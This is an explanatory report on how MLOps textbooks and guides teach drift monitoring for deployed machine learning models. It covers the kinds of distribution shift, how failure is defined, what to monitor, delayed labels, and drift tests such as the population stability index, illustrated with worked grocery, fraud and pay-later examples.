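# Drift monitoring as taught in machine learning operations books, and its use for language models

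## The books, their readers and the basic terms

Drift monitoring means watching a machine learning model after its release to see whether its inputs or outputs have changed from what its builders saw during development. It is part of machine learning operations, or MLOps, the engineering work of deploying models and keeping them useful. Since about 2020, textbook writers, lecturers and software companies have taught engineers roughly the same procedure: define what counts as failure, choose signals to watch, test those signals for change, work out which alarms matter, and retrain the model when its performance has declined. Most of their examples are models that output a number or a category, such as a price or a fraud label, and the vocabulary fits that kind of model best.

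### A grocery model that went stale

Chip Huyen (2022), in *Designing Machine Learning Systems*, opens the chapter on monitoring with a story that an executive told her. His company hired a consulting firm to build a model that would predict how many of each grocery item it needed for the following week. The firm took six months, and everyone was pleased with the results when the company started using the model. A year later the company's numbers were down. The predictions were too high for some items, which expired unsold, and too low for others, so the company lost sales. The inventory team corrected the predictions by hand until they became too bad to use. The company could then pay the same consultants an enormous sum for an update, pay a different firm even more because it would have to learn the system first, or hire its own people to maintain the model.

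This story illustrates most of the basic terms. A *model* is a program that gets its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. This model's inputs, or *features*, were facts about an item and a week, perhaps the price, the month and last week's sales. The number it returned is the *prediction*. The consultants built it from *training data*, records of past weeks that included both the features and the real demand. *Production data* is everything the model received after launch, since engineers call live use "production". The *ground truth* is the true outcome, which is used to score a prediction. For groceries, sales records provide it within days, but imperfectly, because a shop that sells out of milk on Thursday can't tell how much it could have sold by Sunday.

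The story is weak evidence because it is second-hand and leaves out the company's name and the reason the predictions got worse. Shoppers may have changed their habits, the shops may have attracted different shoppers, or a data feed may have broken. Each cause would need a different repair, which is why the books distinguish kinds of drift.

### What can change

Write X for the features and Y for the true outcome. The training data are a sample from the joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of features and outcome. In the free lecture-note version of her chapter, Huyen takes this distribution apart in two ways:

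P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

P(X, Y) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

The first line multiplies how common each kind of input is by how likely each outcome is given that input. The second line multiplies how common each outcome is by how likely each input is among cases with that outcome. Both lines are always true. Huyen introduces Y as the model's "outputs", which can mislead, because the definitions below only work if Y is what really happened, not the model's guess. The three kinds of change differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

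- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Huyen imagines a company that predicts which free users will start paying, with income as one feature. A marketing campaign brings in richer users. The mix of incomes is now different, but a person on a given income is exactly as likely to pay as before.
- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a clinic uses a model to tell flu from colds by the patient's symptoms. Far more patients have flu in January than in October, though flu itself produces the same symptoms in both months.
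- *Concept drift*: P(Y|X) changes, so that the same input now has a different right answer. In Huyen's example a three-bedroom apartment in San Francisco could cost $2,000,000 before COVID-19 and $1,500,000 once people began to leave the city. The apartment is the same.

Covariate shift can harm a model even though the relation of outcome to input has not changed, because the model only approximates that relation, and does so badly where it had few training examples. Evidently AI's *What is data drift in ML*, a guide from a company that makes monitoring software, describes a retail chain whose training data came mostly from sales in physical stores. The model had always forecast online sales poorly, but nobody minded because there were few of them. Then the chain advertised its new app, customers moved online, and the poor forecasts affected a large part of the business.

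The three definitions overlap and are easy to misapply, as one of Huyen's own examples shows. She considers a model that estimates the risk of breast cancer from age. Its training data come from a clinic where women over 40 are over-represented, but the risk at any given age is the same everywhere, so this is covariate shift. She argues that it is also label shift, because a woman with cancer is equally likely to be over 40 in the training data and in production. This does not hold in general, as some invented figures show. Suppose 2% of women over 40 and 0.5% of younger women have the disease. If 8,000 of 10,000 women at the clinic are over 40, there are 160 cases among the older women and 10 among the younger, so 94% of the patients with cancer are over 40. If only 4,000 of 10,000 women in production are over 40, there are 80 cases among the older women and 30 among the younger, so 73%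 of those with cancer are over 40. P(X|Y) has changed, so this is not label shift, even though the overall frequency of cancer has fallen.

Bayes' rule gives the general reason:

P(X|Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) / P(Y)

If P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) are both to stay fixed, then P(X) and P(Y) must grow or shrink by the same factor for every pairing of an input with an outcome that can occur. Where any outcome can occur with any input, there is only one such factor for all of them, and since probabilities add up to one, it has to be 1. Nothing has changed at all. (The exception is a problem in which the input settles the outcome completely.)

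Huyen's other example of label shift is a preventive drug that lowers every woman's risk of breast cancer without altering the ages of those who still get it. This time the term nearly fits, but the example also meets her definition of concept drift, because the chance of cancer at a given age has changed while the ages of women in the population have not. The flu clinic example also fits both definitions, since a cough in January is more likely to mean flu than the same cough in October. Label shift differs from other changes in P(Y|X) in that the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same, so an engineer who learns the new frequencies of the outcomes can adjust the model's probabilities without retraining it to recognize flu.

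Whether a change is called concept drift also depends on the model's features. Evidently AI gives the example of a new competitor whose heavy discounts draw shoppers away from a chain, shrinking the average basket in its stores. This is concept drift for a model with no information about competitors, because the same store in the same week now sells less. If the features had included competitors' prices, much of the same event would have shown up as a change in the inputs.

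*Prediction drift* is a change in the distribution of a model's outputs, as when a fraud model begins to flag more payments than usual. The model may be failing, or fraud may have increased, in which case Evidently AI counts the drift as a sign that the model has adjusted well. Huyen points out that if nobody has altered the model, a change in its predictions generally means a change in its inputs. In pure concept drift, P(X) does not change, so the distribution of predictions does not change either. The San Francisco model keeps valuing the apartment at $2,000,000. Charts of its inputs and outputs show no change, so engineers can detect the error only by checking sale prices.

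*Training-serving skew* is a difference, present from launch, between the data or code used in training and in production. Huyen mentions a cause as small as a different emoji encoding. In Evidently AI's example, the training records include a feature that the live system can compute only late or not at all. The grocery model worked well at launch, so skew is unlikely to explain what happened to it a year later.

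### Where the books use these words differently

Evidently AI uses "data drift" to mean a change in the distribution of a deployed model's inputs, and this report uses that sense from here on. Evidently AI notes that some practitioners use the term more broadly, to cover changes in outputs as well. Huyen prefers "data distribution shift" as the general term, which includes covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. Jan Brabec's lecture *ML System Design and Architecture* (2025) draws heavily on Huyen's book, but it lists "data distribution shifts" as another name for covariate shift and treats concept drift as separate. Huyen's definition of concept drift also requires that P(X), the distribution of inputs, stay the same. Evidently AI does not require this and says that the inputs and their relation to the outcome often change together.

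The sources also disagree about whether drift is harmful by definition, which matters more in practice. Huyen defines data distribution shift as a change in the data that makes the model's predictions less accurate. *ML Operations*, a chapter of the online textbook *Machine Learning Systems*, likewise describes data drift as shifts in the inputs that degrade accuracy. Evidently AI defines drift as a change that *may* lower accuracy. This weaker wording is better, and Huyen herself later supports it when she writes that feature distributions shift all the time and that most of these changes are harmless. If drift is harmful by definition, an engineer who has measured only a change in the inputs seems to have found a fault, even though the measurement doesn't show that accuracy has fallen.

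The writers also disagree on where bad data ends and drift begins. Huyen counts an age column that switches from years to months as a distribution shift, along with a bug on her own team that turned a feature into missing values. Evidently AI would call both data quality problems and tells engineers to rule such problems out before testing for drift. *Monitoring and reliability*, a chapter of Manning's *Machine Learning System Design*, also separates the two. It puts schema changes (changes in the format of the data) and training-serving skew under data quality, and data drift and concept drift under model quality. Training-serving skew is classified inconsistently too. Huyen's example of covariate shift in production includes a model that detects COVID-19 from coughs, trained on recordings from quiet hospital rooms and then released as a phone app. Under Evidently AI's definition, this would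 be training-serving skew, because the mismatch was present on the day of release.

Evidently AI says that none of these terms has a strict definition and that the distinctions rarely matter in practice, because several changes tend to happen at once. This is probably an accurate description of how engineers talk, but the terms separate cases that are detected differently. Engineers can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but they need the ground truth to detect pure concept drift. A team that uses one word for both may believe that a chart of its inputs covers both.

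### The shelf

O'Reilly, a technical publisher, released Huyen's book in May 2022 and rates it intermediate to advanced. The book grew out of lecture notes for CS 329S, a Stanford course on designing machine learning systems. Huyen's *Course announcement* (2020) scheduled the first run for January 2021. In the preface, Huyen writes that people had been asking her for advice since she first taught at Stanford in 2017. The questions she quotes include how often to retrain a model and how to detect shifts in its data, and her short answer to all of them is "It depends." She also had a business interest in the subject. According to her author note, she was chief executive of Claypot AI, a company she co-founded to build infrastructure for real-time machine learning.

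Chen, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Machine Learning*, start from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. O'Reilly published their book four months after Huyen's. It is for data scientists, software and reliability engineers, product managers and business owners. Huyen refers readers to it for failures that have more to do with software than with learning.

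O'Reilly already had two introductions on its list. *Introducing MLOps*, by Mark Treveil and eight co-authors, came out in November 2020 and is for data scientists and application engineers. According to O'Reilly's contents list, it has one chapter on monitoring and the feedback loop, then a long one on governance, and ends with worked cases that include consumer credit and consumption forecasts. Gift and Deza (2021) wrote *Practical MLOps* for beginners and intermediate readers, in effect anyone who knows some data science and Python. They teach MLOps through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

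University teachers have also written textbooks. In *Machine Learning in Production*, Christian Kästner (2025), who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, assumes that the reader can already train a model or build prompts, and asks what it takes to turn these into a product that people can rely on. MIT Press published the book on 8 April 2025, and Kästner also offers it free under a Creative Commons licence. According to Harvard University's *About the Book*, the online *Machine Learning Systems* began in Vijay Janapa Reddi's Harvard course on machine learning for very small devices. Students, researchers and practitioners contributed to the text. *About the Book* lists systems engineers and senior and graduate students of computer science and electrical engineering among the main readers. The book is still growing, and Harvard University's *Introduction to Machine Learning Systems*, from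 a newer edition, is dated 5 May 2026.

*Machine Learning System Design*, published by Manning, is closer to a practitioner's handbook. Its authors, Valerii Babushkin and Arseny Kravchenko, both come from industry. Maven, a site that sells a course by the two, lists Babushkin as a head of data and AI at the oil company BP and Kravchenko as a staff machine learning engineer. They write for practitioners with various job titles, and they warn in the opening chapter that some of the material will be familiar to readers with a background in ordinary software.

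Many engineers will first meet the terms in free web guides, a good number of them written by companies that make monitoring tools, such as Evidently AI, NannyML and Arize. These companies benefit when readers conclude that every deployed model needs monitoring. Evidently AI's guide, last updated in January 2025, advertises the company's cloud service between paragraphs and uses its open-source library in demonstrations. The guide's claim that complex real-world data will always depart from the training data sooner or later should be read with that interest in mind. Its definitions, though, are more careful than those in some of the textbooks, and textbooks contain alarming stories too. *ML Operations* describes a retailer whose recommendation model first raised sales by 15%, then decayed unnoticed for six months until sales were 5% lower than under the original system. The company lost an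 estimated $10 million because its staff had monitored whether the system was running but not whether its recommendations were good. The chapter doesn't name the retailer or cite a source.

### How far Huyen's book travels

Huyen writes on her website that *Designing Machine Learning Systems* has appeared in more than ten languages. Her older page, *Books*, lists Spanish, Japanese, Korean, Polish and Thai. University teachers in several countries use the book. It was the textbook for graduate course 17-691 at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in spring 2023. Keith VanderLinden of Calvin University in Michigan follows the monitoring chapter closely. His *Model Monitoring* slides cite the book and cover Huyen's two kinds of failure, her source and target distributions (the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives), and the same four things to monitor, in that order. His opening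 lecture, *Systems Engineering for Data Science*, uses the book's first figure. Aalto University in Finland keeps a copy of Huyen's lecture notes on drift, *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), on its course site.

Brabec, who builds cyberattack detection systems at Cisco, gave his lecture at the Czech Technical University in Prague in October 2025. He opens with a quotation from the book, adapts its table comparing research and production, and borrows its diagram of a model's life cycle. His reasons why machine learning systems are harder to maintain than ordinary software include covariate shift, concept drift and "silent degradation", a gradual decline with no visible breakdown.

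The book has also reached official training in Europe. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned a curriculum at the request of the Greek authority. Enrico Glerean wrote the curriculum, *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data*, for cybersecurity professionals and for developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. He finished the first version in December 2024, and the online edition has changes as recent as 6 May 2026. The chapter *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* opens with transparency, then introduces the basics of deployment through mistaken assumptions that Huyen warns against, including the belief that a model left alone will keep performing as it did. Glerean tells learners that models work best just after training and "will inevitably degrade over time". He cites only Huyen's book for this,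 and "inevitably" is a strong word for models whose surroundings may change slowly or hardly at all. The pages on drift that follow rely more on research papers and use the word "drift" more loosely than Huyen does, in one place for a fall in performance and in another for a change in the inputs.

Many courses teach drift detection without using Huyen's book. The University of Washington's *MLOps* (2025), a draft syllabus for the autumn term, lists drift detection among the skills an engineer needs and has students build a pipeline that retrains a model periodically. The only book it suggests is *Implementing MLOps in the Enterprise* (2024), by Yaron Haviv and Noah Gift. Carnegie Mellon's *Machine Learning in Production* is based on Kästner's textbook, and its spring 2026 class is open to students with no background in software engineering. In England, the University of Leeds' *Machine Learning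 Operations*, a postgraduate module for 2026/27, includes "model drift detection" on its syllabus, along with deployment tools and the use of graphics processors.

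## Defining failure and choosing what to watch

Before engineers monitor a model for failure, they have to decide what counts as failure. The books define it differently, and each definition leads engineers to watch some things closely and overlook others.

### Failure as a violated expectation

Huyen says a system fails when it violates one or more expectations. Operational expectations concern how the software runs, such as how fast it answers and how many requests it can handle. Predictive expectations concern whether the answers are right. Her example is an English-French translation service whose owners expect a translation within a second and expect 99% of translations to be accurate. If a user enters a sentence and gets nothing back, the service has failed. It has also failed if it mistranslates one sentence after another, but a single wrong translation is not necessarily a failure,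 because the owners don't expect every translation to be accurate.

Operational failures usually leave an obvious trace, such as a timeout or an error page, but predictive failures often don't. The service returns a wrong translation as quickly as a right one and in the same format, and the reader may have no way to tell. This is why Huyen says that machine learning systems often fail silently. Baier and Dragiev, in *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, give an example from online payments. A program that feeds the model starts sending amounts in euros instead of cents, so an €80 order reaches the model as 80 instead of 8,000, and the model assesses it as an 80-cent order. Meanwhile, every server is running and every response arrives on time.

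Such failures don't show up on the engineers' dashboards, but other people sometimes notice them. In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) told an audience of reliability engineers that model quality is hard to monitor and that many incidents are therefore "detected first in public".

Huyen separates causes of failure that could affect any software from those specific to machine learning. In the first group, a software package may break after its maintainers have gone out of business, someone may deploy an old version of the model by mistake, a processor may overheat, or a server may go down. The second group includes badly collected data, poor training settings and training-serving skew. She spends the most time on shifted data, edge cases and degenerate feedback loops, which appear after launch.

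Data can shift suddenly, for example when a competitor changes its prices or a celebrity mentions the product. It can also shift slowly as language and customs change, or seasonally, such as when people order more rides in the snow.

An edge case is an input on which the model makes a catastrophic mistake. Huyen distinguishes it from an outlier, which is an unusual input. A pedestrian on a highway is an outlier for a self-driving car, but not an edge case if the car detects the person and reacts properly. She imagines a car that drives safely 99.99% of the time and may have a catastrophic accident the other 0.01%. In a footnote she calls it a bit safer than the average human driver, because there were 15.8 road deaths per 100,000 licensed drivers in 2019, or 0.0158%. But that death rate is per year. If the car's 0.01% applies to each trip, a person who takes two trips a day can expect a catastrophic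 accident about every 14 years. Before anyone can monitor an expected failure rate, someone has to specify whether it is per trip, per year or per some other unit.

In a degenerate feedback loop, a model's predictions influence the data that engineers later use to judge and retrain it. Suppose a music service ranks song A slightly above song B. More people click on A because it is at the top, and those clicks lead the model to rank A even further above B. Huyen's other example is a model that screens résumés and favours a feature such as a degree from Stanford. Recruiters interview only the people it recommends, so the company hires only people with that feature, and the next version of the model gives the feature even more weight.

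These loops are hard to monitor because accuracy measured by clicks can stay high while the recommendations get worse. One warning sign is that the recommendations become more alike over time. Huyen also describes a method, proposed by Chia and colleagues in 2021, that groups items by how often people have interacted with them (fewer than 100 times, 100 to 1,000 times and so on) and measures accuracy separately for each group. If the model does much better on popular items, it is probably biased towards them. A service can break the loop by showing some items at random. According to Huyen, TikTok shows each new video to a small random audience before deciding whether to promote it. The drawback is that some users see videos they don't like.

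### How often machine learning is to blame

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, a chain of programs that prepares data and trains models continuously. They sorted the outages by whether machine learning was at fault and by whether spreading the work across many computers caused the problem. Most of the outages did not centre on machine learning, and Huyen reports that 60 of 96 failures had causes not directly related to it. Some happened because a scheduler made a mistake or a program joined data from several sources incorrectly.

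McGlohon (2021) gives different figures for the same review in *Demystifying ML in Production*, with 30% of the failures "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems", meaning systems that run on many connected computers. Sixty out of 96 is 62.5%, which would leave 37.5% for machine learning. The figures may differ because a failure can be related to machine learning without being inherent to it. In both accounts, most of the failures had ordinary causes.

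The review covers a single pipeline at a company with unusually large systems, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. It could also include only the failures that somebody noticed. This bias matters for drift monitoring, because a model that lost a little accuracy each month without anyone investigating would not be among the 96. Huyen expects the share of failures specific to machine learning to grow as the tools for running models mature. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which also draws on outages, is consistent with the general finding and describes most of what goes wrong in large machine learning systems as "basic, not subtle".

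A team should therefore have ordinary software monitoring before it adds drift tests. Huyen's operational metrics include response time, requests per minute, the percentage of requests that succeed, and processor and memory use. Companies often also promise customers a level of uptime. A promise of 99.99% a month allows a little over four minutes of downtime. A drift test might catch a bad join, because the join would change the values that reach the model, but it can't replace an alarm that goes off when a scheduled job doesn't run.

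### Alerting on harm to users

Site reliability engineers, as Underwood and McGlohon were at Google, start from harm to users. Their standard advice appears in *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering. A *symptom* is what has gone wrong from the user's point of view, such as a page that loads slowly. A *cause* is the reason for it, such as an overloaded processor. Google advises engineers to put much more effort into catching symptoms than causes, and to worry only about causes that are definite and about to do damage. Before adding an alarm, they should ask whether it definitely means that users are suffering and whether anyone can do something about it. They should never set off an alarm just because "something seems a bit weird," except in narrow security work.

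Google recommends four basic measurements for any service: latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many there are), errors, and saturation (how close the system is to its limits). Errors include cases where a server reports success but delivers the wrong content, which is the closest item on the list to a wrong prediction. Google notes that only a test of the complete system can detect these cases. Such a test depends on knowing what the content should be, which is possible for a web page but not yet for a prediction about the future.

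By this standard, few drift alarms should wake anyone up, because a change in a model's inputs is only a possible cause of harm and often causes none. Baier and Dragiev nevertheless recommend alarms on inputs, with good reason. In their example, a model decides whether online shoppers may pay after delivery. The company needs weeks to find out who paid, and by then it may have lost a great deal of money. Google's rule works well when harm shows up quickly, as it does on a slow website. When it doesn't, engineers have to choose between watching possible causes and learning about the damage late. They can still send drift alarms to a queue for working hours and page someone only for measured harm.

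In the first chapter of O'Reilly's *Reliable Machine Learning*, Chen and colleagues adapt this approach to models. They use *service-level objectives*, which are thresholds that define whether a system is doing its job, such as 99.99% of requests succeeding within 150 milliseconds. For an imaginary online yarn shop, they suggest objectives for the servers, the training runs and business measures such as how often shoppers click on recommended products and how much revenue the recommendations bring in. They also suggest checks that require no knowledge of what a model does, such as whether a new model is about the expected size and loads without errors.

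Model quality is the hardest item to monitor on Chen and colleagues' list, because there is no objective measure of "good enough". Suppose the shop gives poor recommendations to people who are buying needles but not yarn. If it has done so since launch, this is a chance to improve the model, but if the recommendations were good last week, it may be an emergency. The measurement is the same in both cases, so the engineer needs the history to decide how to respond. Chen and colleagues let product and business managers decide which results are acceptable.

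Murphy and Underwood, two of the book's authors, take a stronger position in the later *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*. They argue that the quality of the final output is the only metric that matters for the reliability of machine learning, but admit that it is hard to set an alarm on it, because an alarm needs a specific metric and a stable threshold. Teams can monitor their servers instead, but will then miss many things that matter. They cite a 2024 survey by the Institute for Ethical AI and Machine Learning in which half of the practitioners said they did not monitor how their model performed in production.

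### Planning for a model that will be wrong

Kästner starts from the whole product in *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of his Carnegie Mellon University textbook. He advises designers to treat a model as an unreliable component that will sometimes be wrong for reasons nobody can predict. A wrong prediction is a mistake by that component, but the system fails only when the whole product violates one of its requirements in the real world, for example when a driverless train traps a passenger in its doors. *From Models to Systems*, another chapter, explains that designers should start with the product because they need to know what the system is for before they can decide whether it should act on a prediction automatically or have a person check it.

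Kästner borrows several methods from safety engineering. In *fault tree analysis*, a team starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. The train traps a passenger if its camera system misses the person and the pressure sensor in the door also fails, or if an operator has switched off the safety system. The team then looks for ways to make a failure require more events, perhaps by adding a second pressure sensor. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, the team starts with the components, lists the ways each one can go wrong, and works out what would follow. A model that suggests email replies could be slow, or its suggestions could be off topic, impolite or offensive, and each fault calls for a different precaution.

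Some precautions work even if nobody notices the mistake. Kästner's course slides give the example of guardrails, which are fixed rules that limit what the system can do with a prediction. Other precautions let people undo the damage, as when an online marketplace lets a seller appeal after a fraud model has blocked the account. Drift monitoring cannot limit what the system does with a prediction or undo the damage.

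Kästner also warns against assuming that a model's mistakes are random. An obstacle detector could be right 99.99% of the time and still consistently fail to detect people in wheelchairs. Running several copies of the model would not help, because each copy would make the same mistake. Models trained separately on the same data tend to share mistakes too.

### One lending model under each definition

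Baier and Dragiev's pay-later model makes a good test of the three approaches. When a shopper wants to buy shoes and pay after they arrive, the model has a few hundred milliseconds to estimate the risk that the shopper will never pay. Suppose that 100,000 shoppers a month ask for this option and the company expects the model to judge at least 95% of them correctly. Among them are 2,000 people who have recently moved to the country and have no payment history there. The model refuses all of them, although 1,880 would have paid. It is right about 97% of the other 98,000. In total it makes 95,180 correct decisions out of 100,000, so it meets its target while wrongly refusing nearly every newcomer. (These figures are invented.)

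Under Huyen's definition, the system has not failed unless somebody has written down an expectation about newcomers. It would count as failing if overall accuracy fell to 93%, even if no shopper complained. The definition can cover any kind of harm, but only if somebody has anticipated the harm and set an expectation about it.

A reliability engineer would agree that the refusals hurt users but might never notice the harm. The page loads normally, and the shopper uses a card or goes elsewhere. Fewer than 2% of shoppers are affected, so overall sales figures hardly change. An engineer who watches only what users experience would also miss the opposite mistake, which is giving credit to a shopper who never pays. That shopper has no reason to complain, and the company takes the loss.

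Kästner would have the company ask at the design stage what should happen when the model wrongly refuses someone. If the product must give every reliable customer a way to buy, the company could offer other payment methods and have staff review refusals. A newcomer would then lose the purchase only if the model refused, the other methods didn't work and the review also went wrong. These measures reduce the harm without making the model more accurate. But the company can plan for newcomers only if somebody thinks of them, and Kästner accepts that fault trees are never complete. The company also can't learn from a plan drawn up before launch that refusals have since doubled.

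The approaches are more useful together because Kästner's analysis gives a team a way to find the expectations that Huyen's definition depends on, and the reliability engineers' questions help the team decide which violations need an immediate response.

Whichever definition the company chooses, it can't calculate the figure of 95,180, because it never learns whether the shoppers it refused would have paid. It can check only the people it approved, so its accuracy figures leave out the newcomers altogether. One solution, similar to TikTok's random audiences, is to approve a small random sample of the shoppers the model would refuse and see how many pay. The company would lose some money on those who don't, but it could estimate how many good customers it turns away.

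### Four things to monitor

Once a team has decided what to expect, it needs data that would show when those expectations aren't met. Huyen lists four things to monitor, each from a different stage of producing a prediction. The table applies them to the pay-later model, from the earliest stage to the last.

| What to monitor | In the pay-later model | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Order records and customer forms as they arrive | No processing step has altered them yet | Many formats, often under another team's control |
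| Features | Order total, number of past orders | A fixed format that simple rules can check | There may be hundreds, and most changes are harmless |
| Predictions | Estimated risk that the shopper won't pay | One number, available at once | It doesn't show whether the estimate is right |
| Accuracy-related metrics | Share of approved shoppers who paid | Closest to what the company wants to know | Available weeks later, and only for approved shoppers |

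Data becomes more orderly as it moves through these stages, and it gets closer to what the company cares about. Across the first three rows, it therefore becomes both easier to monitor and more relevant, as with a prediction compared to a set of order records. But changes also become harder to explain. If the average predicted risk jumps, the shoppers may have changed, or any of the processing steps before the prediction may have a bug. Accuracy, in the last row, matters most, but the company cannot calculate it until it has the ground truth.

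Engineers often can't access the raw inputs because a separate data team collects them and passes on a partly processed version. Huyen says that most commercial monitoring tools focus on features instead. The simplest checks are rules about a feature's values. An engineer can require that the median order total stay within a range, that a country code come from a fixed list, or that one value always exceed another. The first rule would probably catch the confusion of euros and cents within minutes. Free software such as Great Expectations includes many such checks. Running them takes computing power, though, and a company with hundreds of models may have hundreds or thousands of features for each.

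Watching features can also miss data that is no longer being updated. Baier and Dragiev describe a table that another team has stopped updating. If a feature counts a customer's visits in the past week, the counts fall towards zero and the engineer eventually sees a shift. If a feature doesn't depend on a recent period, its distribution stays the same and a drift test detects nothing, even though the model is using old data. A simple check of when the table was last updated would reveal the problem in both cases.

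Predictions are the most common thing to monitor, according to Huyen, and they are good for catching obvious faults. If a fraud model answers "not fraud" to every payment for ten minutes, an engineer can see that something is wrong long before any customer disputes a charge. But predictions cannot reveal pure concept drift, as the San Francisco apartment example showed.

### Late labels and substitutes for them

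In some tasks, the right answer becomes available without anyone having to label it. For example, Google Maps predicts how long a trip will take and can compare that with the real duration when the trip ends. Huyen calls such answers *natural labels*, and calls the time between a prediction and its answer the length of the feedback loop. The loop lasts seconds for a suggested TikTok video but can last weeks for clothes that a company chooses and sends to a customer.

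Even with a short feedback loop, someone has to decide how long to wait. Recommendation services rarely hear that a user disliked something, so they wait for a set time and treat the absence of a click as a "no". A shorter wait gives results sooner but misses later clicks, so the service underestimates how often people click. Huyen cites a 2021 study by Twitter's advertising team, which found that most clicks on an advertisement came within five minutes but some came hours later.

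Fraud detection has a long feedback loop. A cardholder typically has one to three months to dispute a payment, after which the bank presumes that an undisputed payment was legitimate. If a fraud model breaks on 1 March and the window is 90 days, the labels for that day's payments are not final until 30 May. Until then the model looks better than it is, because fraudulent payments that cardholders have not yet noticed count as correct approvals. Huyen points out that labels this late are fine for quarterly reports, but that the fraud a faulty model lets through in the meantime could bankrupt a small business.

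The bank can get an earlier view by comparing payments of the same age. For example, it could compare the share of March payments that customers disputed within 14 days with the same share for February. This would show a sharp rise in fraud within weeks, as long as customers haven't changed how quickly they complain, but it won't reveal the final amount.

Carnegie Mellon University's course slides list several ways to get labels when a system doesn't receive them automatically. A company can pay people to label a sample of live cases, invite users to report mistakes, observe how users react, or wait for the outcome. According to the slides, the resulting data often approximates correctness only weakly, and some methods reveal mistakes but never successes. A weak measure can still be useful if the team tracks its trend. For example, user complaints can't show that a translation service is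 99% accurate, but the team should investigate if complaints per thousand translations double in a week.

Such a stand-in is called a *proxy*. Huyen's example is YouTube's recommendations. How often people click on a recommended video is an incomplete measure, because a misleading title can attract clicks too. She therefore advises also tracking how long people watch and how many finish (the completion rate). If clicks hold steady while the completion rate falls, the recommendations may be getting worse. Other causes, such as a run of longer videos, could also lower the completion rate, so the team should look at some of the recommendations before blaming the model.

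Baier and Dragiev use the model's inputs as their proxy, which is weaker evidence. A falling completion rate reflects how users responded to the recommendations. A change in the inputs shows only that the model is now receiving cases unlike those in its tests, so its test results may no longer apply.

### Breaking results down

An overall figure can hide a serious problem in a small group, as it did for the newcomers who wanted to pay later. Google's engineers warn that a web service may take 100 milliseconds on average while 1% of requests take five seconds, so they recommend counting how many requests fall into each range of times instead of relying on the average. Chen and colleagues want the yarn shop to measure revenue by region or type of customer, as well as in total.

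A breakdown can also show that the model has not got worse. Suppose the pay-later model is right about 98% of regular customers and 88% of new ones. If an advertising campaign raises new customers' share of the total from 10% to 30%, overall accuracy falls from 97% to 95%, even though the model is as accurate on each group as before. An engineer who saw only the total might search for a bug or retrain the model on the same kinds of data. With the breakdown, the engineer might instead collect more information about new customers.

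The model version matters for the same reason. Companies often send a new version only a small part of their traffic at first. If the new version handles 5% of requests and makes mistakes in 8% of them, while the old version makes mistakes in 4%, the overall error rate rises only from 4% to 4.2%, which nobody would notice on a chart. Recording the version also shows when someone has deployed an old model by accident, one of the ordinary failures on Huyen's list.

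Engineers can make these comparisons only if they have planned for them. Huyen uses the term *observability* for setting up a system so that people can work out from its records what went wrong. She wants an engineer to be able to list every user who got a wrong prediction from model A in the last hour, sorted by postcode. This requires the system to store the model version, the time and the user's location with each prediction, and to add the true outcome when it arrives. A company that never recorded which shoppers were new to the country cannot later check how the model treated them.

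A team can divide its results only so finely before the groups become too small to distinguish real changes from chance. If 50 newcomers get credit in a week and two default, the default rate is 4%. One more default would raise it to 6%, a 50% increase that could easily be chance.

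## Testing for drift and setting thresholds

If 1,000 newcomers had got credit instead of 50, a rise in the default rate from 4% to 6% would probably not be due to chance. A drift test applies this reasoning to a whole distribution by measuring how far recent data differ from earlier data and comparing the result with a threshold. Setting the threshold is the hard part, because a difference that could easily be chance in a small batch of data can be clear evidence of drift in a large one.

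### One test from start to finish

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether shoppers who ask to pay later are placing larger orders than they used to. The engineer takes 1,000 orders from the training data as the *reference window* and the latest 1,000 orders as the *current window*, then sorts the orders in each window into bins by their total. In the reference window, 50% are under €50, 30% are between €50 and €150, and 20% are over €150. In the current window, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

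The engineer then reduces the difference to a single number. A common choice is the *population stability index*, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here q is a bin's share of the reference window, p is its share of the current window, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding the results for all the bins. The small orders contribute (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50), which is 0.022. The middle bin contributes nothing. The large orders contribute (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20), which is 0.041, so the PSI is 0.063. Growing and shrinking bins both add to the PSI, so changes never cancel out, and the PSI is zero only if each bin's share is the same in both windows.

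Finally, the engineer compares the result with a threshold. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change, so this test raises no alarm, even though the share of large orders has risen by half. The same orders could have triggered an alarm with different windows, bins, statistics or thresholds.

### Choosing the windows

The reference window in this example is fixed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a lesson by Mohandas in the Made With ML course, describes this as the typical setup, with the reference taken from recent training data and the current window sliding forward as new data arrive. A fixed reference suits a trained model because the model's test results apply only to data like those it was tested on. A fixed reference also reveals slow change. If the average order grows by 1% a week, each week looks much like the one before, but after a year the average is 68% above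 the reference.

The alternative is a *rolling reference*, which consists of the most recent periods and moves with the current window. Brugman, Sostak and colleagues (2022) present *popmon*, a free monitoring package from the bank ING that offers both kinds. They give the example of a price that rises every year with inflation. A fixed reference may eventually cause an alarm that reflects only inflation, whereas a rolling reference adapts to the trend. But a rolling reference adapts to harmful trends just as easily. Teams can run both, using the rolling reference to catch sudden changes and the fixed one to catch gradual ones.

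Regular cycles cause trouble with either kind. Huyen gives an example in which day 15 looks like drift if the reference is days 9 to 14, but looks normal if the reference is days 1 to 14. If the cycle is weekly, this happens because day 15 is the same day of the week as days 1 and 8, which the shorter reference leaves out.

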